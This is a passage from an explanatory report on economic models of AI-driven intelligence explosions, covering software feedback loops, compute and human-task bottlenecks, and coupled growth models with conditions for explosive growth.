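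Eth and Davidson argue that AI labour would be abundant at that point. Training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. In 2025 they estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect further efficiency gains to reduce this requirement soon afterwards.

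Abundant AI labour gives a one-off jump in the speed of research. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on r. Eth and Davidson argue that we can estimate r before AI does the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. After a downward adjustment for fixed compute, their best guess for r is between 0.5 and 2. Under their assumptions, they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%. Forethought's figure for the software loop is about 50%.

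They don't expect r to stay above 1 forever, since software on a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit. But they see no reason for this limit to be only slightly above the level of the first fully automated research systems. Progress could still be fast with r below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The most doubtful step is applying a value of r from human research to AI research. This assumes that λ and β stay roughly the same when the researchers are copies of one system instead of different people. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, since they can share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. But identical copies might all pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. It is also uncertain whether a doubling of research always produces the same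 number of software doublings. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from other technologies and from the economy as a whole. Eth and Davidson think the rule is more plausible than the main alternatives, but acknowledge that a mistake here could overturn their analysis.

### Experiments and retraining

L stands for labour alone, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. In the past, researchers had more of it almost every year, so some of the progress credited to people in a simple calculation may be due to chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also makes experiments need less computing power. If doubling $A$ halves the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments, just as it can run twice as many AI researchers. AI researchers might also design experiments more carefully, stop them once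 the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. Small experiments can also be informative about large systems. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Small experiments may not be enough, however. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best systems, the savings from better software disappear. Eth and Davidson also concede that each new generation of chips may have made new easy improvements possible. If so, these would run out once the hardware stopped changing, and β would be higher in a software-only loop than in the historical data. Their replies show that a shortage of experiments need not stop the loop, but they don't establish how much the shortage would slow it. Working that out requires including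 compute as a separate input in the research equation.

The equation also omits training time. In the equation, a better algorithm produces more AI labour immediately, but a new frontier system can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that some improvements need no retraining, and that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the system. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve systems, so progress accelerates less than the basic equation implies. A toy model by Davidson suggests that getting from full automation to superhuman AI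 would take between one and three times as long with retraining. Ord expects training times to reach a floor eventually, which would end this kind of acceleration.

### More labour or more intelligence

If $A$ rises a thousandfold in the software-only loop, the company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as capable as the first. It could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed, which would avoid some duplicated work. Either way, no AI researcher can solve a problem that the first could not have solved with more time.

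Eth and Davidson try to include intelligence by broadening the definition of $A$. They count any improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises the output of AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This leaves the equation unchanged, but it assumes that enough copies can always substitute for greater ability. The conversion would fail for any problem that no number of average researchers could solve.

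Ord keeps the narrower definition and regards the model as a rough lower bound on the speed of progress. At every point, AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The fastest path presumably combines both kinds of improvement, so leaving one out should make the predicted progress too slow.

This reasoning applies only to the omission of intelligence. Leaving out experiments and training time makes the predicted progress too fast, so progress in a real software-only loop could still fall below the curve.

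## When AI does only part of the research

In the software-only loop, AI labour is the only input to research. Actual research also needs people, for any tasks that AI can't yet do, and computing power for experiments. To include them, a model puts the research input, R, where Jones's equation has the number of researchers:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

R combines AI labour (N) with a second input (Z), which can stand for human labour or experimental compute. If software improves while Z stays fixed, the outcome depends on how well AI labour can substitute for Z.

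### Combining a plentiful input with a scarce one

Most models combine the two with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

$$R = \left[aN^{\rho} + (1-a)Z^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The weights a and 1 − a set the importance of each input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and it stays the same whatever the amounts. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Many papers report ρ, sometimes written θ, instead of σ. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is the Cobb–Douglas function, $R = N^aZ^{1-a}$.

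Suppose both inputs have a weight of ½ and start at 1, and AI labour then rises to 10. If they are perfect substitutes, R is their ordinary average, 5.5. Under Cobb–Douglas it is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. At σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, 2/(1 + 1/10), or about 1.8, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 2.

In the last case, research is done in stages, and the stages that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. Suppose a study of commuting takes programmers ten days to prepare and interviewers another ten days to carry out. If programming becomes ten times as fast, the study takes 11 days instead of 20, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, the interviews would still take ten days.

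| AI labour | Perfect substitutes | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 15 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

After a tenfold increase, σ = 1 and σ = 0.83 give similar results, but in the long run only σ = 0.83 has a ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights. Raising the scarce input's weight from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83, and from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5.

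### When the loop still accelerates

The feedback depends on the elasticity of research input with respect to AI labour, which works out as

$$s = \frac{aN^{\rho}}{aN^{\rho}+(1-a)Z^{\rho}}.$$

With chips and Z fixed, software that is 1% better supplies 1% more AI labour. Research input then rises by s%, and research goes λs% faster. The feedback exponent is therefore

$$m = 1 + \lambda s - \beta,$$

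which exceeds 1 when s times r exceeds 1. If AI does everything, s is 1 and this is the condition r > 1 from the software-only loop.

Under Cobb–Douglas, s is always equal to the weight a. If AI does a share f of many equally important tasks and people do the rest, that weight is f, so the loop explodes when

$$f\,r > 1.$$

The company with r = 1.3 from the software-only loop, whose first doubling of software took six months, has progressively faster doublings only if AI does more than 77% of the research tasks. At 90%, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and the singularity comes after about 76 months instead of 44. At 50%, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. For a company with r = 0.7, doublings don't get faster even if AI does all the tasks.

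If σ is below 1, s falls as AI labour becomes abundant. In the example with σ = 0.5, s falls from 50% to 9% after a tenfold increase in AI labour and to 1% after a hundredfold increase. The threshold that r must exceed therefore rises from 2 to 11 and then to 101. Eventually s approaches zero and m approaches 1 − β, the value for a human workforce of constant size. If σ is above 1, s rises towards 100%, and the long-run condition is again r > 1.

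Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the same three cases for experimental compute. In their model, an explosion with σ below 1 requires β to be negative, meaning that a given amount of research yields larger percentage gains as software advances. A constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model the possibility of an explosion depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below 1.

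### Tasks that only people can do

Aghion and colleagues used a version of this reasoning in 2017 to study automation, dividing work into many tasks, some of which machines can do. As machines get better at their tasks, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the total cost and increasingly determine how fast the whole process goes. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) says this effect is why Aghion and colleagues emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also use a task model to study how AI affects economic growth.

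Tadepalli applies the model to an AI company. His reason for dividing research into tasks is that Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the task model, AI labour is useful only for the share f of tasks that AI can do, however many copies the company runs. If H is human labour, the research input is

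$$R = \left[f^{1/\sigma}N^{\rho} + (1-f)^{1/\sigma}H^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

as long as AI labour is plentiful enough for people to leave the automated tasks entirely. With unlimited AI labour, R approaches

$$\frac{H}{(1-f)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

At σ = 0.5 and f = 0.5, this ceiling is 4H, twice the one in the simple example, because people can now change jobs. In the study of commuting, instant programming cuts the total time from 20 days to 10. If the programmers then join the interviewers, doubling that team, the interviews take 5 days.

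The table shows the research input at σ = 0.5, with human labour set to 1.

| AI labour | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the first row, AI supplies the same amount of labour as people do, and automating more than half the tasks brings no benefit. Beyond that point, AI labour would be spread so thinly that people would go back to doing some of the automated tasks. A company therefore needs both to automate a large share of tasks and to have a lot of AI labour.

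For a company with r = 1.3 and f fixed at 90%, the condition s > 77% holds only while AI labour is between about 3 and 24 times human labour. Below that range, people still do too much of the work, and above it, the 10% of tasks that only humans can do limit progress. Software growth would accelerate for a while and then slow down, although research would still be much faster than before. This result depends on f staying fixed. Tadepalli shows that the loop can still explode if the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

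### How strong bottlenecks have been

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, tries to quantify the bottlenecks in research generally. He considers a laboratory that splits a fixed budget between people and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. He assumes that a third of the budget initially goes on machines, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in official statistics.

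At σ = 0.5, unlimited productivity in everything machines already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that work, and laboratory equipment and buildings did the rest, the limit would be 1.44 times. Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. If machines became infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of human tasks, progress could be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over roughly half of human tasks, however productive they become at the tasks they already do.

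These figures depend heavily on σ = 0.5. The most direct evidence that Benjamin Jones cites is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The abilities appeared to be complements in every field, and σ was about 0.5 in the median field. However, the study compared different people, and replacing a person with AI may not work the same way.

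He also points to research tools that already far outperform people. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. This shows that a huge gain on one task needn't transform a field, but it is weaker evidence about σ. Under Cobb–Douglas, making a task with a 1% weight a trillion times more productive raises the total by only 32%, so slow progress could mean either that tasks are hard to substitute for one another or that arithmetic was never a large part of economics.

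Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up some fields more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so highly capable AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on physical experiments and would gain less. AI research is hard to classify because it produces software, but many of its experiments need large numbers of chips.

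### The price of experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models. Even if AI did all the thinking, the experiments would still need compute.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate how much this weakens the loop under Cobb–Douglas. If a company buys its inputs efficiently, the elasticity of research with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending and take two thirds as a central value. That leaves labour with an elasticity of one third, so the loop needs r > 3 even if AI does all the labour. With this correction, all their estimates of λ/β fall below the threshold, even though Cobb–Douglas puts no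 ceiling on what AI labour can add. With σ below 1, the loop would weaken further as AI labour grew.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should multiply its research compute per employee by $2^{\sigma}$. That ratio would stay the same if σ were 0, double if σ were 1, and quadruple if σ were 2.

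Whitfill and Wu compiled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, and the price of compute came from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job postings and salary websites. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

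In the first specification, the inputs are labour and compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not increase progress unless the number of experiments also increases.

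The two specifications differ on which input became cheaper. In one, the price of a given amount of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. Companies also spent a larger share of their research money on compute, which suggests that it can replace researchers. In the other, the largest models grew so fast that experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

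Neither estimate is robust enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu note that if compute itself were the right input, adjusting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second specification also relies more heavily on the one-third assumption, which fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. Under that assumption, research compute and training compute always move together. Once the regression controls for training compute, relative prices can explain only differences in headcount, so this is a very indirect test of whether experiments limit research.

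Most of their alternative calculations give similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89, which is still within the margin of error. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Making experiments need less compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck. For example, a 2014 estimate for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. At that value, with equal weights on labour and capital, AI research on a fixed stock of chips could never go more than about five or six times as fast. But such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence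 explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of giving a factory more workers, not cleverer or faster ones.

The most important reply, which Eth and Davidson also make, is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ. If better software increases the number of useful experiments as fast as it increases AI labour, the bottleneck disappears and the condition is again r > 1. This is true even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

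The objection is that useful experiments may have to grow with the best models. In the second specification of Whitfill and Wu, the number of experiments is

$$\text{experiments} = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}},$$

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise the number of experiments, because they make experiments and frontier models more powerful in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, but AI researchers who got steadily better at learning from small experiments would raise it and loosen the bottleneck.

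Forethought also replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is good evidence against σ = 0, where fewer experiments would have meant slower research. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.5, because the number of researchers multiplied over the same period and could have made up for part of the loss.

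AI may also improve by several routes, some of which need few large experiments. Companies would presumably switch to whichever route made the best use of abundant AI labour. Studies of whole economies tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganise production. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

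It concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply maximum speeds that seem implausibly low to its author and the AI researchers he consulted. At 0.83 the maximum is 32 times today's speed, so on this view bottlenecks would matter little at first. But that figure assumes equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the maximum is less than 8 times today's speed.

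A high maximum speed also doesn't guarantee acceleration. With σ = 0.83, equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, a tenfold rise in AI labour makes research 2.8 times as fast but lowers s from 50% to 39%. Software growth would then keep accelerating only if r were above 2.6. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends more on whether experiments can be made to use less compute than on the exact value of σ. After allowing for bottlenecks, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

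### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, x is high and compute is less of a constraint. Finally, they would measure how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms, because a software-only explosion is less likely if data played a large role.

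Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning teams random amounts of both labour and compute, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour could make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doublings are too small to reveal much about σ, however. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research input by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.5 with perfect substitutes. A manager's guess is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these. A hundredfold increase in labour would give factors of about 2, 10 and 50, and AI labour makes an increase of that size practical. Companies may already be producing some of this data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal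 coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The models and total compute were changing too, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

Testing whether small experiments predict results at full scale is harder because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, it requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

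## Adding output and investment: a coupled model solved for its growth rates

A chip shortage holds research back only until someone builds more chips, and AI that does useful work in the wider economy earns money to pay for them. Better software raises output, and part of that output buys new chips. The new chips run more AI workers, who raise output further and also improve the software. This investment loop and the software loop use the same chips and software, so a model has to solve them together.

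### Three equations

The smallest model with both loops is

$$\dot{A} = \delta(AK)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},\qquad Y = (AK)^{f}L^{1-f},\qquad \dot{K} = sY.$$

The software equation is the same as in the software-only loop, except that K can now grow. It assumes that AI does all of the software research and that experiments never delay that research.

In the output equation, Y is what the whole economy produces in a year, and L is now the human workforce. AI labour, AK, does a constant share f of the economy's tasks, and people do the rest. The function is Cobb–Douglas, so a shortage of people slows output but never caps it. The human workforce grows at a rate n that the modeller sets.

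In the investment equation, a constant share s of output goes into compute. Compute never wears out, and a unit of output always buys the same amount of it, so chips never get better or cheaper. The model includes no other capital, such as factories or power stations.

Several of these assumptions are plainly false. For example, chips last only a few years, and each generation costs less for the same computing power. The model shows how two loops reinforce each other, but its growth rates are only illustrative and should not be read as forecasts.

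### Solving for growth rates

A and K have no simple formula over time, because each depends on the whole history of the other. Their growth rates are much easier to work with. Dividing each flow by its stock gives

$$g_A = \delta K^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta},\qquad g_K = sA^{f}K^{f-1}L^{1-f}.$$

The next step is to take logarithms, which turn products into sums and exponents into multipliers. For software this gives

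$$\ln g_A = \ln\delta + \lambda\ln K - (\beta-\lambda)\ln A.$$

Now differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of ln K is the growth rate of K, the derivative of ln A is the growth rate of A, and the constant disappears. Doing the same for compute gives two equations that contain no levels at all:

$$\frac{d\ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_K-(\beta-\lambda)g_A,$$

$$\frac{d\ln g_K}{dt} = f g_A-(1-f)g_K+(1-f)n.$$

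Software growth speeds up when compute grows quickly and slows down as improvements get harder to find. Compute growth speeds up when better software or a larger workforce raises output, and slows down when compute grows faster than the output that funds it. The constants δ and s drop out of the growth-rate equations, so a country that saves twice as much ends up with more compute but not a higher long-run growth rate.

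On a balanced growth path, both growth rates are constant, so both left-hand sides are zero. If r is below 1, this means that

$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\,g_K,\qquad g_K = n+\frac{f}{1-f}\,g_A.$$

Substituting one into the other gives

$$g_K = \frac{(1-f)(1-r)\,n}{1-f-r}.$$

Output grows at the same rate as compute, because $g_K$ equals sY/K and can only be constant if Y and K grow together. With r = 0.5, software grows at that rate too. If the workforce grows by 2% a year, the results are:

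| Automated share of output, f | Steady growth of compute and output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.5 or more | No steady rate |

At f = 0.5, the denominator is zero. Above that, the formula gives a negative growth rate, which is impossible because nothing in the model makes compute shrink. Steady growth therefore requires f + r < 1.

### The phase diagram

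A phase diagram with the growth rate of compute on the horizontal axis and that of software on the vertical axis shows how an economy moves between growth rates. Software's growth rate is constant along a straight line through the origin with slope r/(1 − r). Above this line it falls, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than AI labour, and below the line it rises. Compute's growth rate is constant along a second straight line, which starts at n on the horizontal axis and has slope (1 − f)/f. To the right of this line it falls, because compute is growing faster than output, and to the left it rises.

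If f + r is below 1, the compute line is steeper than the other line, and the two cross at the balanced growth path. The economy moves towards this crossing from any starting point. Raising f makes the compute line flatter and moves the crossing outwards. If f + r is above 1, the lines never cross, and both growth rates rise without limit in the widening wedge between them.

When f + r is exactly 1, the lines are parallel, and growth accelerates forever, but very slowly and without reaching a singularity. With f = r = 0.5, λ = 1 and n = 2%, the growth rates eventually rise by about 0.7% a year (from 10% to 10.07%, for example), so they take about a century to double.

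The economy can approach a balanced growth path just as slowly. Suppose λ = 1, β = 2, and software and compute both start growing at 3% a year. With f = 0.49, compute growth reaches 5.8% after a century and takes nearly 400 years to reach 25%, even though its steady rate is 51%. With f = 0.51 there is no steady rate, yet compute growth after a century is only 6.4%, so it would be hard to tell from a hundred years of data which side of the threshold the economy was on.

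Beyond the threshold, the time to the singularity has a simple formula if the population is constant. The two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio and rise together, with

$$\frac{dg_K}{dt} = \kappa g_K^2,\qquad \kappa = \frac{\beta(f+r-1)}{\beta+f-\lambda}.$$

The singularity then comes after $1/(\kappa g_K)$ years. With the same λ and β, f = 0.6 and compute initially growing at 10%, that is 80 years, and compute growth doesn't reach 20% until year 40. If AI does all the work in production (f = 1), it takes 20 years. Growth eventually explodes once the threshold is crossed, but this can take decades.

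### Switching the feedbacks off

Removing one link at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives long-run growth rates for r = 0.5 and, unless stated otherwise, n = 2%.

| Version of the model | f = 0.4 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Compute 6%, software 6% | Explosion |
| People do the software research | Compute 2.7%, software 1% | Compute 3.5%, software 1% |
| Software doesn't raise output | Compute 2%, software 2% | Compute 2%, software 2% |
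| Compute is fixed | Software growth fades to zero | Software growth fades to zero |
| Population is constant | Growth fades to zero | Explosion |

When people do the research, software grows at rn, or 1% a year, whatever happens in the economy. Using AI in production still makes output grow faster, but not explosively. When AI does the research but its software has no effect on output, investment can grow only as fast as the population. If compute is fixed, software improves more and more slowly, because r is below 1.

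When f = 0.6, neither loop produces an explosion alone, but the two together do, because new chips provide the extra AI labour that the software loop can't.

Below the threshold, population growth is the only lasting source of growth, so every steady rate in the table is a multiple of n. Above the threshold, the feedback loops can sustain growth even without population growth.

### Increasing returns in inputs that output can buy

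The condition f + r > 1 is an instance of a more general argument about returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use it as one of their main reasons to take very fast growth seriously. (They call growth explosive when annual world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, which doesn't require a singularity.)

Suppose that output can buy every input to production, and that doubling all the inputs multiplies output by $2^d$. If the economy invests a constant share of output and keeps the inputs in proportion, the total stock of inputs, X, grows according to

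$$\dot{X} \propto X^{d}.$$

This is the single feedback equation with m = d. Constant returns to scale (d = 1) produce exponential growth, and increasing returns (d > 1) produce a singularity.

There is a good reason to expect increasing returns. A second factory with the same machines and number of workers as the first should make the same amount, so physical inputs have roughly constant returns. But a better design can be used in both factories at no extra cost. Doubling both the number of factories and the productivity of the design would quadruple output.

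Modern economies can't buy more people the way they buy machines, which is why their growth hasn't become explosive. In Kremer's model of the distant past, higher output effectively did add people, until population growth stopped rising with income. AI that can replace workers would restore that link, since companies could use profits to create more labour.

Better designs also get harder to find. Once Erdil and Besiroglu include this, the condition becomes

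$$r+d>1,$$

where d now covers only the physical inputs that output can buy. They take r ≈ 0.32 from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so d has to exceed 0.68. This r describes productivity in the whole US economy, and r for AI software could be much higher.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics literature that they revised in September 2025, reach the same condition by a shortcut. If compute keeps pace with output, K is proportional to $(AK)^f$, which makes AI labour, AK, proportional to $A^{1/(1-f)}$. Putting this into the software equation gives a feedback exponent of

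$$m = 1+\frac{\lambda}{1-f}-\beta.$$

Investment therefore multiplies the λ term of the software-only loop by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at f = 0.5 and 10 at f = 0.9. The exponent exceeds 1 when f + r > 1. In Trammell and Korinek's own version, technology raises the productivity of the whole economy rather than of AI labour alone, but the threshold is the same.

The shortcut falls short of a proof, because compute lags behind output when growth accelerates. The proof turned out to be surprisingly tricky. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that the 2017 paper he wrote with Aghion and Benjamin Jones contained an error at this point. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced a simpler one. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek extend the condition to networks of research sectors in *When Does Automating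 AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

Adding r = 0.32 to Trammell and Korinek's figure of 33% for capital's share of output gives a rough estimate of 0.65 for a present-day economy, compared with the threshold of 1. To reach 1, AI would have to take over a little more than half of the tasks that people now do in production, and companies would have to be able to buy research in the form of AI labour. But this calculation again relies on Cobb–Douglas. With σ below 1, scarce human tasks would limit output just as they limited research input.

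The threshold also depends on the inputs to research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI research may require information from real economic activity, such as records of how people learn on the job. If the research input grew in proportion to output instead of AI labour, the condition for an explosion in the three-equation model would become f(1 + r) > 1. With r = 0.5, AI would have to do more than two thirds of the work in production instead of half. A high r could no longer cause an explosion on its own, because the left-hand side is zero when f = 0.

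### Fast growth without better technology

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology stands still and returns to scale are constant. Output then depends on ordinary capital and on labour, which now includes AI systems that each do the work of one person. If a worker of this kind is cheap enough, the economy can grow by more than 30% a year simply by buying more of them. Using US data on output, capital and employment, they find that this requires

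$$\text{cost per AI worker} \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000,$$

where s is the share of output that goes into AI workers and other capital.

They estimate the cost from hardware. One estimate of the human brain's computing speed is $10^{15}$ operations per second, or about $3\times10^{22}$ a year. At 2023 prices, this much computing cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to save at least 20% of output, which many countries do.

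The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If matching the brain takes $10^{16}$ operations per second, a worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. If chips and other capital lose 30% of their value every year, the required saving rate rises from 20% to 40%. The calculation also leaves out the robots needed for physical work and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years.

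Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If machines can do everything people do, including making more machines, and each machine builds A machines a year, output grows exponentially even if A stays constant. If A grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of output rises exponentially. They conclude that automating production has a more reliable effect on growth than automating research alone. With a growing population and r = 1/3, automating research alone would raise the long-run rate of technological progress only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

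Research could still surge for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as efficient as the brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months. No economy's output doubles that fast, so much of this growth must have come from better chips and a rising share of spending on them, neither of which the three-equation model includes. That share could rise further, since information-processing equipment of every kind accounts for less than 2% of US output, but it can't rise forever.

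Partial automation can also cause a large, one-off rise in output. If AI labour were unlimited and did 90% of tasks, with σ = 0.5 and people free to move to the other 10%, output would rise a hundredfold, for the same reason that research input did in the task model. Output would grow 58% a year if this rise took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their least robust argument, partly because AI labour may be far from unlimited. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

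### Obstacles to the loop

Governments could prevent AI from doing part of the work. In the three-equation model, a law could keep growth steady without banning AI altogether, because keeping f below 1 − r would be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu mention requiring human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals, restricting large training runs and limiting the use of copyrighted data. The first AI systems able to replace workers will probably need enormous data centres, which are easy to find and inspect.

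However, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last for decades across the whole world. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a given ability requires, so enforcement would need ever closer surveillance. Countries would also have strong economic and military reasons to break the limits. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and tried to stop exports of its new machines, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at between 10% and 33%.

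The English example is only partly relevant because it shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, whereas a rule that reserves certain jobs for people applies at home, where courts and licensing bodies can enforce it. Such a rule could also greatly limit output if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. With a quarter of tasks reserved for people and σ = 1/3, output could rise at most eightfold. Even then, growth would average 30% a year if output rose eightfold in eight years.

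Investment cannot increase some natural inputs, such as land. If these inputs have a constant share of output, they limit how large f can become. Trammell and Korinek put that share at less than 5%, so f could still reach 0.95, and any r above 0.05 would be enough for an explosion. Even if technology improved at a constant rate set outside the model, fully automated production could grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third.

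The share of natural resources might not stay at 5%, though. If resources are hard to replace, their share rises as everything else becomes abundant, and growth eventually slows. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that σ between energy and other inputs is well below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over long ones. Very fast growth would give the economy less time to adjust, so the short-run values may be the relevant ones.

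Physical quantities suggest roughly how soon these limits would apply. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu report that towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold without using resources more efficiently. At 30% a year this would take less than 18 years, so by this argument explosive growth could occur but could not last a century. They again put the probability that scarce inputs prevent explosive growth altogether at 10% to 33%.

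Building things also takes time. A chip factory or power station that someone pays for today may not produce anything for years. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by making actual investment an average of past spending, with recent spending counting most. In the simplest version, without ideas or human labour, an average lag of T years reduces the growth rate from $g_0$ to the value of g that solves

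$$Tg^2+g = g_0.$$

A lag of two years would reduce growth of 50% a year to 31%, and a lag of five years would reduce it to 23%. Erdil and Besiroglu call this effect minor, which seems to understate it, although growth would still be many times faster than today. In the three-equation model, a lag of this kind does not change the steady growth rates, because investment and output still grow at the same rate on a balanced growth path.

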